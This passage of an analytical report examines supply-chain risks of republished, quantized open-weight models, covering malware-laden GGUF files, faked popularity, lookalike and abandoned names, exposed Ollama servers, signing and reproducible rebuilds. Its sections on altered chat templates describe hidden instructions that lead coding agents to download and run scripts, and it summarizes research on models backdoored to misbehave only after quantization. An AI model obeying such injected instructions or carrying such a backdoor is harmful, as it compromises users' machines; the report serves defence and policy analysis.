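The known rate is far lower. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads a month for the site's 3,000 most popular models, so roughly one download in a million was malicious. At that rate, the expected loss from skipping the check is less than half a cent.

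The risk is higher for users who download models modified to refuse fewer requests. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes all five models as "uncensored". Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of reduced-refusal variants. Measured against that total, the rate rises to about one in 18,000 and the expected loss to 28 cents. These are rough figures from different periods, and they include only malware the scan could recognize. But even for these users, the true rate would have to be more than a hundred times higher for an hour of checking to be worthwhile.

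For a company, however, checking a reduced-refusal variant would be worthwhile if an infection would cost it $5 million. At that cost, an hour's check pays for itself if one download in 100,000 is harmful. Neither calculation includes losses to customers or strangers, so even users who weigh their own costs correctly will check less than would be best for everyone.

Most people judge a copy by its download count, its likes and whether they recognize the name. These signals are easy to check and carry some information, because users tend to complain about a file that doesn't work, but attackers can fake them. In May 2026, an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls these numbers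 almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts behind the likes, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

Attackers can also fake popularity on a larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes accounts that gave one another about 340,000 GitHub stars, roughly 200 per repository. The pages advertised game cheats rather than language models, but they led visitors to password-stealing malware.

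### Trust in a few republishers

A well-known republisher's name is a better guide than a download count, because the republisher has a reputation to lose and other people test its files. Relying on one careful republisher is also more efficient than having many users each check the file.

A handful of accounts supply over a fifth of downloads of recent models and most downloads of reduced-refusal variants. A mistake in one of these accounts' copies reaches many users, and so would a deliberate change.

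A republisher's account is valuable to an attacker because users already trust the name. NousResearch's re-upload of Llama 3 8B, for example, gets about 350 downloads an hour. Someone who took over the account and replaced that model for 18 hours would reach about 6,300 downloads, 2.6 times as many as the five malicious models in Düzgün's scan had collected.

None of the incidents described below is a takeover of this kind. The attackers used new accounts and imitated other people's models, and security researchers showed that they could claim abandoned names. Concern about a takeover is therefore based on how many people these accounts reach, and it is hard to say how likely one is.

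### Code that comes with a model

Most originals now come in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Loading a safetensors or GGUF file does not normally run the uploader's code, except for the restricted script in a GGUF file's chat template. Older PyTorch files and repositories with their own Python code can give the uploader control of the user's computer.

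The imitation Privacy Filter used Python code. Its page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a start file or a script. On Windows, the script fetched malware that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord accounts and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, it failed without showing an error. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

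This was a real attack, but the number of victims is unknown because the download count was inflated and people who downloaded the files without running them were not infected. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it.

HiddenLayer also found six related repositories under another account, with nearly the same script. Five had "GGUF" in their names. The attackers advertised one as a merged model, one as an uncensored version of Gemma, and one as a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude, which are the same features that draw people to legitimate variants. A GGUF model doesn't need a Python script from its uploader to run, so an instruction to run such a script is a good reason not to continue.

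### Flaws in the programs that read models

A model file can be dangerous to open even if its format contains no code, because its safety also depends on the program that reads it. The program relies on numbers in the file, such as the length of each table of weights. If it doesn't check them, a malformed file can make it read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. This may only crash the program, but in the worst case it lets whoever made the file run code on the user's computer.

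Some of the serious flaws disclosed in 2026 affect these programs when they act as servers. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in the llama.cpp component that spreads a model over several machines. Anyone who could reach that component over a network could crash the server or possibly run code on it. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and the fix came out on 24 November, two days before the flaw was made public. The component is optional, and people with one computer don't need it. Pentest-Tools' *Ollama < 0.17.1* lists another flaw, which could leak information from older versions of Ollama.

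People who run originals face the same flaws, because they use the same programs, but a stranger's copy may have been built to exploit one. The makers of the malicious models that Düzgün and HiddenLayer describe did not need such a flaw, because they used ordinary features of the software or persuaded the user to run something. Of all the dangers of a copied file, this one has the least evidence of actual harm.

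### Altered chat templates

The chat template is an easier target than the program that reads it. The user's software applies the template to every message, but the chat window doesn't show the text the template adds. Düzgün explains that llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted engine, so it can't give commands to the computer directly. But the template can still add instructions to the conversation for the model to follow.

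The five models in Düzgün's scan did this in two ways. An account called Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows trojan hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models never read. (The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data.) The models worked normally. On 26 November 2026, the account changed both models' templates so that every reply would begin with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack the trojan and give the attacker remote control of the computer.

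An account called timdedid aimed its three models at people who use coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with enough permissions could follow that instruction without the user doing anything unusual.

ThreatRoundup reports 1,946 downloads for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's three. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template used to get people to start it. Most of the 1,946 downloads were probably of these earlier copies, because the new templates had been online for only about a day when Düzgün noted the total. The title of Düzgün's article refers to over 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of people or agents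 who ran the commands is unknown.

Removing the models took a few days and was incomplete. The Hong Kong report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by 黃, says they had been downloaded 2,807 times by the time they came down on 29 November. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found that all five repositories were disabled that day, but an exact copy of one file was still on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads.

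Researchers demonstrated such attacks before criminals used them. Düzgün cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested hidden template instructions on 18 models and four programs for running them. Some stayed inactive until the user typed a particular phrase, so a short trial conversation would not have revealed them.

A template can also change after a clean download. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's agent software that could let a malicious web page reach Ollama on the visitor's computer. The page could then rewrite a model's template, adding hidden instructions that would remain in every later conversation. Oasis Security disclosed this as a weakness, not as an observed attack. Still, checking a file only when it is downloaded may not be enough.

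### Lookalike and abandoned names

Whoever controls the account and repository names in a one-line download command decides what the command fetches. The imitation Privacy Filter relied on people not noticing that the account was "Open-OSS" instead of "openai". An attacker who gains control of the correct name can deceive even users who check it.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an outsider can substitute their own model for a company's without stealing a password. Once a user deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Suppose a company is bought, moves its model to the buyer's account and deletes its old account. Hugging Face forwards requests for the old name to the buyer's account, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an outsider then registers the old name and uploads a model under it, those programs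 download the outsider's model.

The two researchers tried this on abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models in the cloud, still offered to customers. In each case they registered the name, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it through the service. The code gave them access to the machine that ran the model. Vertex AI showed a green tick beside models that Google had verified could run there, and a customer could easily mistake the tick for a sign that a model was safe.

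This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They also found thousands of public software projects, some of them well known, that referred to models by names an outsider could claim. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained. The risk grows with time because a tutorial or script can keep pointing to an account for years after its owner has lost interest.

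### Altered weights

Even a file with the right name, a clean template and no extra code can contain weights that someone has trained to misbehave. This is harder to detect, because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. A user has to test the model's behavior, and which version they test matters a great deal.

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed that a model could look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized. They tested three models and nine GGUF types. In the clearest result, quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. In two other tests, it raised the rate at which models inserted chosen content into their answers by 85.0 points and the rate at which they refused harmless requests by 30.1 points.

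Testing the original model does not show that a quantized copy is safe, because the copy runs on rounded weights that the test did not cover. A good score for the original is normally a fair guide to the quality of a 4-bit copy, but not if someone has prepared the model to behave differently after rounding.

The republisher in this scenario can be honest. An attacker publishes a fine-tune that passes every test at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. A trusted republisher quantizes it in the usual way, and users download the misbehaving copy. Rebuilding the file from the same source would not reveal the problem, because it would produce the same copy. Only testing the quantized file could reveal it, and few publishers do that.

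The danger is greatest for fine-tunes and merges from unknown people. A quantized copy of Google's own Gemma would carry such a change only if someone altered the weights between Google's page and the republisher's, or if Google itself published a tampered model. Egashira and colleagues proved that the attack works, but they made their models for research, so their result is not evidence that anyone has used it. If someone had, users might well not know, because a programmer who finds a security hole in generated code will usually assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

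### The user as operator

A provider that sells access to a model has staff who watch for abuse, install updates and control who can log in. A user who runs a copy locally takes over these jobs, often without realizing it.

When first installed, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, but it asks for no password. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that if the user opens it to the internet, anyone can use the models on it, download new ones, copy them or create their own. Changing a single setting is enough to expose it, and a user may do so for a harmless reason, such as reaching a desktop computer from a laptop.

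*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. That is a cumulative total, and most of these machines were not open all the time. The researchers saw 36 per cent of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. A home connection can also change its address, so one computer may be counted as several hosts.

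Single-day counts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) also tried to remove decoys, which are computers that security researchers leave open to watch attackers.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | Hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Hosts that appeared to run Ollama | 21,100 |
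| Censys | The same day | The same, without suspected decoys | 10,600 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Servers that answered a test question | 1,500 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| Rapid7 | The same day | Servers with signs of outside access | 4,209 |

Thousands of servers are therefore probably open to strangers on a given day. The falling totals don't prove that users have become more careful, since the companies used different methods.

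Over 48 per cent of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study reported that they could call tools, which means the model could run code or fetch data through other software. An outsider might use such a model to reach files or accounts. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk of open servers. However, a server can report this ability even if its owner has not connected any tools, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on dangerous set-ups than a count of them.

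Most of the hosts ran the same few models in the same formats. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common families, and Q4_K_M appeared on 48 per cent of hosts. Formats of about four bits made up 72 per cent of the precisions the researchers saw, against 19 per cent for 16-bit weights. This is evidence that compressed copies are the norm on users' own machines, which download counts could not establish, but neither measure shows that users prefer them. A single flaw in how programs handle Q4_K_M could also affect nearly half of these hosts at once, though this risk is so far hypothetical.

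Rapid7's scan, which Cornelißen summarizes, found signs that outsiders had used 54.8 per cent of the open Ollama servers. On 3,091 servers, someone had left markers in the list of models, some of them containing the server's own address. On 1,817, the list included models loaded from a bare internet address instead of a normal hub. These traces show that strangers got in, but not what damage they did. Even an owner who chose a careful republisher may be running a server to which someone else has added models.

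Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware that used its victims' hardware to earn cryptocurrency. It mainly targeted LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many AI models, and a document-conversion tool, but it also hit Ollama servers. The infected machines then searched for and attacked new victims, so each owner's mistake also put others at risk.

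An owner may hardly notice a stranger who only uses the model. Under the earlier assumptions, keeping an RTX 5090 busy around the clock adds about $30 to $40 a month to the electricity bill. A spammer gets that computing for free, without an account that a provider could close. The people who receive the spam bear much of the harm, and the owner has little financial reason to look for the problem.

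None of this depends on whether the model is an original or a copy. Quantization matters because it lets far more people run a model at home, including many who have never managed a server. But professionals leave servers open too. Censys found many of the open servers at cloud companies, and Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2 per cent of 36,769 exposed AI services required a login at the web level. Paganini's figures come from Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the subject.

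### How an API compares

Using an API avoids all these risks but brings others. The table compares a local copy from a republisher with a closed model from a provider.

| Question | Local copy | API |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the conversations? | The user, and anyone who breaks into the computer or finds an open server | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Who can change the model? | The user, or an intruder | The provider, at any time |
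| Who repairs a fault? | The user, after hearing about it | The provider, for everyone at once |
| What can a thief use at the owner's expense? | Electricity and hardware | Paid access, through a stolen key |

The main disadvantage of an API is data exposure. Every request passes through the provider's computers, so the customer has to trust the provider's staff and security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes insiders among the possible attackers on AI systems, since operators can have access to logs, prompts and model versions. The survey lists possible threats but does not count actual incidents.

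Software between the customer and the provider adds another weak point. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes two flaws in LiteLLM, which has more than 90 million downloads a month. One could let an ordinary user take control of the gateway. The other could send the secret keys for paid AI services to an attacker, who could then run up bills in the owner's name. Unless the owner has set a spending limit, a stolen key can cost far more than stolen electricity. The company Check Point found both flaws, and an update fixes them.

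API customers also can't be sure they are using the same model as last month. A provider can change the model behind a name, or its hidden instructions, and customers see only the answers. There is little public evidence on how often providers do this without notice. A local file stays the same until the user replaces it, which suits a company that has tested a model for a particular job, but also means that its faults remain.

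Users of closed models can also download malware. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes fake apps, including one named after GPT-6 Astra, that installed a cryptocurrency miner and could have installed anything else. Their pages ranked among the top results on Google. But people who use the provider's website don't need such an app, while a local user always has to download a model.

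A hosted open model lies between the two. The customer doesn't run a stranger's file on their own computer, and the host has the staff and the incentive to check it. But the host can read the customer's requests, and the customer usually can't verify which copy the host is running.

Nobody seems to have compared how often local users and API customers come to harm, so the choice depends largely on what the user has to lose. A leak at a provider exposes what the customer sent, while a trojan in a model file can expose everything on the computer. A hobbyist who asks for recipes on a laptop full of saved passwords therefore has more to lose from a bad file than from a leak, even if the chance of a bad file is tiny. A hospital's main concern is its conversations with the model, which may include patient records. It can keep them in the building and still avoid most strangers' files by running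 a compressed copy from the model's own developer, such as Alibaba's 8-bit Qwen, on a server closed to the internet.

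## How could checking a copy become easy?

Checking a copy will become common only if it takes users almost no time. Skipping the check costs an average of 28 cents for a reduced-refusal variant and less than half a cent for downloads in general, by the rough figures in the previous section. At $50 an hour, 28 cents pays for 20 seconds of a user's time, and half a cent for about a third of a second. The software, the model hub or the republisher therefore has to do the checking for home users. A remedy also has to keep what people wanted from the copy, usually a small file, a low price and no waiting. For example, a safe 62.6 GB original won't fit on a user's 24 GB card.

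### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so two people can check whether they have the same 60 GB model by comparing their 64-character hashes.

Comparing hashes is enough to check an unchanged re-upload. A hub that holds both the developer's files and the copy can do this and label the copy as identical, with almost no effort from anyone. Patodiya used this method to find that Ollama's broken Phi-3.5-mini file was also on Hugging Face in two repositories with unrelated names.

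A hash helps only if the user knows which one to expect. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a person or company. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual method for models, in which software lists every file and its hash in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. With Sigstore, a free signing system, publishers don't have to look after a long-lived key. They prove who they are through an existing online account, and a public log records the identity and the signature, as *Sentry* (2025) explains.

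The user still has to know whose signature to look for. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it as inputs. Without that step, the "Open-OSS" account that imitated OpenAI could have signed its malware and passed the check.

Google (2025) promotes signing as a way to verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This works for unchanged files. If Google signs the 62.6 GB of Gemma 4 31B, the signature covers only the hashes of those files. A 4-bit copy has different contents and therefore a different hash, so users can't use the signature to tell which 4-bit files are faithful to the original.

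The republisher can sign the copy instead. The user then knows who made it and that nobody has changed it since. However, Liu and Tsai point out that a republisher who had tampered with the model could still give it a valid signature.

A republisher's signature would still help against a stolen or abandoned account. If llama.cpp or Ollama recorded who signed a user's first download from an account, it could reject a later file signed by someone else. An attacker would then need the owner's signing identity as well as the hub account.

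Large companies have paid for most of the tools. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025), the open-source security foundation behind the program, thanks contributors from Google, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the project and sells AI security products, reports that Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting the standard.

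Few users benefit yet, because they have to do the checking themselves. To follow Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, they must install two tools and get an API key, which takes far longer than 20 seconds. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing checks during downloads is still manual on servers too, although Red Hat ships an add-on that can check models on a company's servers before the models start. The makers of home software would have to build in something similar, though most of the benefit would go to users and honest republishers.

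### Rebuilding a copy from its source

Someone who doesn't trust a republisher could quantize the same source model again and compare the hashes of the two copies. Programmers already check ordinary software in a similar way. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a free operating system, where independent rebuilds of over 96 per cent of packages come out identical.

They then measured how often an outsider could do the same for popular GGUF files. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no GGUF weights. They examined one file from each of the remaining 198, a Q4_K_M where possible. To follow their protocol, an outsider needs the source weights, any importance matrix, the version of the quantization software, and a record of how that software was compiled (turned from code into a runnable program). None of the 198 repositories provided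 all of this.

| What the repository provided | Repositories, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix, counting weights on the parent model's page | 148 |
| The same, with the source weights in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp version, on the model's page | 19 |
| The compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that matters | 0 |

The figure is zero partly because the GGUF format has no standard field for these details. The records are missing, but it may still be possible to rebuild the files.

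To find out what was missing in practice, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's repositories, taking a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models. Using only the details on the model pages, they reproduced just one of the 8-bit files. Two undisclosed settings explained most of the failures.

One setting was the precision of each table of weights, which Liu and Tsai could read from the published files. The label "Q4_K_M" did not fully specify it, because bartowski had kept some tables at higher precision than llama.cpp's standard recipe does.

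The other setting controls rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant figures and has to calculate 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.69 becomes 1.7, the sum is 1.755 and the answer is 1.8. If it rounds only at the end, the sum is 1.745 and the answer is 1.7. When llama.cpp searches for a block's scale, the same kind of difference can determine which of two almost equally good scales it picks, and the stored codes may change too. In recent releases, the default build for Apple's processors combines multiplication and addition into one step, while the one for Intel and AMD processors (x86) does not.

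When both settings were right, Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files on an x86 computer and in five on an Apple one. The one file they couldn't reproduce on either computer came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the processor it is compiled on. They tried six configurations for that file, and the best matched only 170 of its 339 tables.

Seven out of eight is probably better than an outsider could expect with other republishers, because bartowski discloses more than most. The study did not cover GPTQ or AWQ copies. It also compared only the weights, so it could not have detected a harmful chat template.

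### What a manifest would have to record

For a rebuild to work without guessing, Liu and Tsai recommend that the republisher sign a manifest that covers:

- the hash of the source weights
- the precision of each table
- the hash of the exact importance matrix, with the matrix itself available
- the quantization software's version, compiler settings and processor type
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

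The republisher has to supply the importance matrix because an outsider may be unable to recreate it exactly. Liu and Tsai ran the same model on the same sample text with the stated software version, but none of the 186 entries in their matrix matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.006 per cent, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables.

llama.cpp's developers could have it write most of the manifest automatically, because it already has access to the weights, the recipe and the matrix when it makes a file. A change proposed in July 2026 would also make the program round in the same way on every computer tested. Perplexity differed by only 0.06 per cent in Liu and Tsai's test, too little to distinguish from chance. The developers had not adopted the change by September.

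Under Liu and Tsai's proposal, independent volunteers or companies would rebuild popular files and publish the results in a public log. The download program could check the log, so users would not have to rebuild anything themselves. If a rebuild took an hour of someone's time, worth $50, and 10,000 people relied on it, the cost would be half a cent per person. But no single user has a reason to pay the full $50, so a hub, a foundation or a large company would probably have to.

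Checking only a sample would not save much. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks of 256 weights. If an attacker changes m of N superblocks and someone checks k at random, then approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−k × m ÷ N)

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered superblocks, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000. If the attacker altered only one, the checker has to rebuild almost every superblock in the copy.

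Accepting a copy that nearly matches is also risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that a checker who doesn't know how the republisher compiled the software could overlook about two million small, randomly placed changes in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A few well-chosen changes can matter more. The researchers got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small edits to the weights for one token. Their statistical tests missed the edits, but an exact comparison would have caught them.

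An exact match does not show that the source is safe. If the source weights were trained to misbehave after rounding, an honest checker who rounds them will produce the same harmful copy. The manifest also provides no check on the importance matrix, which a republisher could choose with bad intentions. A match does not show that the copy works, either. Patodiya rebuilt five files exactly, but both the originals and the rebuilds were useless.

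### Quantized copies from the developer

The simplest way to remove doubt about a republisher is for the developer to publish the small, quantized file. The developer's signature would then cover the file people run, and the model would still need little memory.

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight models from August 2025, with most of the weights already at about four bits. The smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, so users don't need anyone else to compress it. Those who use llama.cpp still need a GGUF version, but a format conversion seems easier to check than quantization. The evidence for this is limited to one model, for which Liu and Tsai reproduced such a conversion exactly.

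People will use official copies. Alibaba's own 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, has about two-thirds as many downloads as the original. But it does not fit on a 24 GB graphics card, so people with those cards still need something like bartowski's 4-bit file. Official GGUF files are also rare. The Qwen team made only about 0.2 per cent of the GGUF conversions of its models.

A developer could serve a large share of home users with a single official Q4_K_M file, since 48 per cent of exposed Ollama hosts in the SentinelLABS study had a model at that level. It would not need to match the 21 files that Unsloth offers for Gemma 4 31B.

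The developer may also choose more carefully which quantization levels to offer. Ollama's builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B failed at four low-bit levels. Qwen offers only two of those levels, and its files solved 102 and 125 of the 164 problems in Patodiya's full test. This is only one model, and bartowski's file at the lower of these two levels did about as well as Qwen's, solving 104.

A developer that published official quantized copies would pay for calibration, testing and storage, and might be blamed if a 3-bit copy performed badly. In return, it would keep contact with users who now go to republishers. Official copies would not satisfy people who want fewer refusals or a specialist fine-tune, and if the official copies were gated, some users would still choose ungated ones.

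### Checks by the hub

Model hubs are well placed to check files because one scan can protect everyone who downloads the file later. Hugging Face already works with outside scanners, including one from Protect AI, a company whose documentation is cited in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). But scanning did not stop the imitation Privacy Filter from topping the trending list.

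Some useful checks need very little data. Liu and Tsai downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB of each GGUF file, the part that holds the metadata, including the chat template. A hub could compare that template with the developer's and show any difference. Legitimate bug fixes would also be flagged, so someone would have to review them or keep a list of approved versions. The same part of the file gives the size of every table, so a hub could work out where the weights should end and detect extra data after that point, such as the trojan in Mir2k's models.

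The hub also has to rescan a file whenever it changes, as Mir2k's did. Hubs would need to share their findings so that a file disabled on Hugging Face does not stay available on Ollama.

Safer formats, such as the safetensors files that most originals now use, remove one kind of danger without any work by the user. GGUF has spread quickly because it makes it convenient to run models locally, so users got the added safety without giving anything up. Neither format protects someone who follows instructions to run a separate script, and GGUF still carries a chat template.

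Functional tests address a different problem, files that are harmless but don't work. Patodiya proposes that registries first compare a copy's perplexity with the original's, then run the 30-second coding screen. A file would pass if its perplexity is acceptable and it solves at least nine of the 15 problems. The registry would test doubtful files on the full set of 164 problems. It would rebuild near-total failures with an importance matrix or withhold them.

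The registries in Patodiya's study document no such test, and even known faults persist. In 2024, llama.cpp's developers found that many GGUF files lacked a setting for splitting text into tokens. Two years later, it was still missing from 26 of the 305 Ollama tags. Fourteen of these work anyway, but all 12 builds of deepseek-coder-1.3B do badly, and Patodiya could not establish whether the missing setting is the reason. A registry could detect that it is missing without running the model.

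The table compares what the checks could catch. The entries follow from how each check works, not from a trial.

| Problem | Republisher's signature | Exact rebuild | Hub scan | Functional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A republisher alters the weights while quantizing | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Someone hides malware after the weights | No | Only if it compares the whole file | Yes | No |
| Someone adds a harmful chat template | No | Only if it includes the developer's template | Often | Sometimes |
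| A thief replaces a file in a trusted account | Yes, unless the thief can sign as the owner | Yes, if the weights differ | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The source misbehaves only after quantization | No | No | No | Only if it tests that behaviour |
| A faithful copy does not work | No | No | No | Yes |

The hub or the republisher would pay for scans and tests, and users would benefit without losing time or memory. A hub also gains if users trust it more, but users who can't tell tested files from untested ones have no reason to prefer a hub that tests. Publishing the results beside the download button would let users see the testing that the hub paid for.

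### Faster gates

Getting through a gate with automatic approval already takes only minutes. It could take a single click if the download program displayed the terms, recorded the user's agreement and passed on the details the hub already has. Hugging Face's group collections already do part of this, so a developer with an enterprise subscription could put its quantized copies behind the same approval as the original.

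A one-click gate would suit developers such as the makers of Apertus, who want a record of consent and a way to send updates. Meta, which screens Llama applicants, would have to stop rejecting people, but it would lose little control because anyone it rejects can find an ungated copy. The hub would pay for the software. Users would save up to several days, though it is unclear how many would return to the original model.

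Gates can also hinder checking, as with the two broken Llama files that Patodiya did not rebuild. A developer could reduce this problem by giving independent checkers access in advance and by openly publishing the hashes of gated files, so that anyone could check whether a re-upload is unchanged.

### What EU law asks of people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies even if the model is free to download or the provider is outside the EU. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), although providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025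 into compliance.

The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the main test, summarized in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects how general, capable or risky the model is. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

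Small republishers come nowhere near that limit. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, at about six calculations per parameter for each token:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. The small LoRA fine-tune described earlier took 1.9 × 10¹⁷, about a millionth as many. Reaching the limit would cost almost $1.9 million at the lowest rental price used earlier. Quantization involves no training, so it adds nothing to the total.

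Someone who doesn't know how much computing the original model took can use a fixed limit instead. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives that limit as a third of 10²⁵ calculations.

Removing refusals is a harder case because it can make a capable model much more dangerous with very little computing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third limit, which would exclude almost everyone who makes reduced-refusal variants. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the underlying test as a case-by-case assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret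 the Act.

An EU ban could also affect some of these variants. According to Mayer Brown, from 2 December 2026 the EU prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. A company that offers an altered image generator as a finished application is an obvious target. It is less clear whether the ban applies to someone who uploads only the weights, since a model on its own is not necessarily an AI system.

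A republisher who became a provider would mainly have to document the changes and any new training data. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid some of the paperwork, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. None of these duties requires an ordinary republisher to sign a file, test it or record how to rebuild it. Enforcement has also been light so far. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

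Extending the documentation rules to everyone who quantizes a model would burden thousands of hobbyists, many of whose files hardly anyone downloads. Hugging Face could instead require a manifest only from its most downloaded accounts, since the 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's study belong to just 61 publishers.
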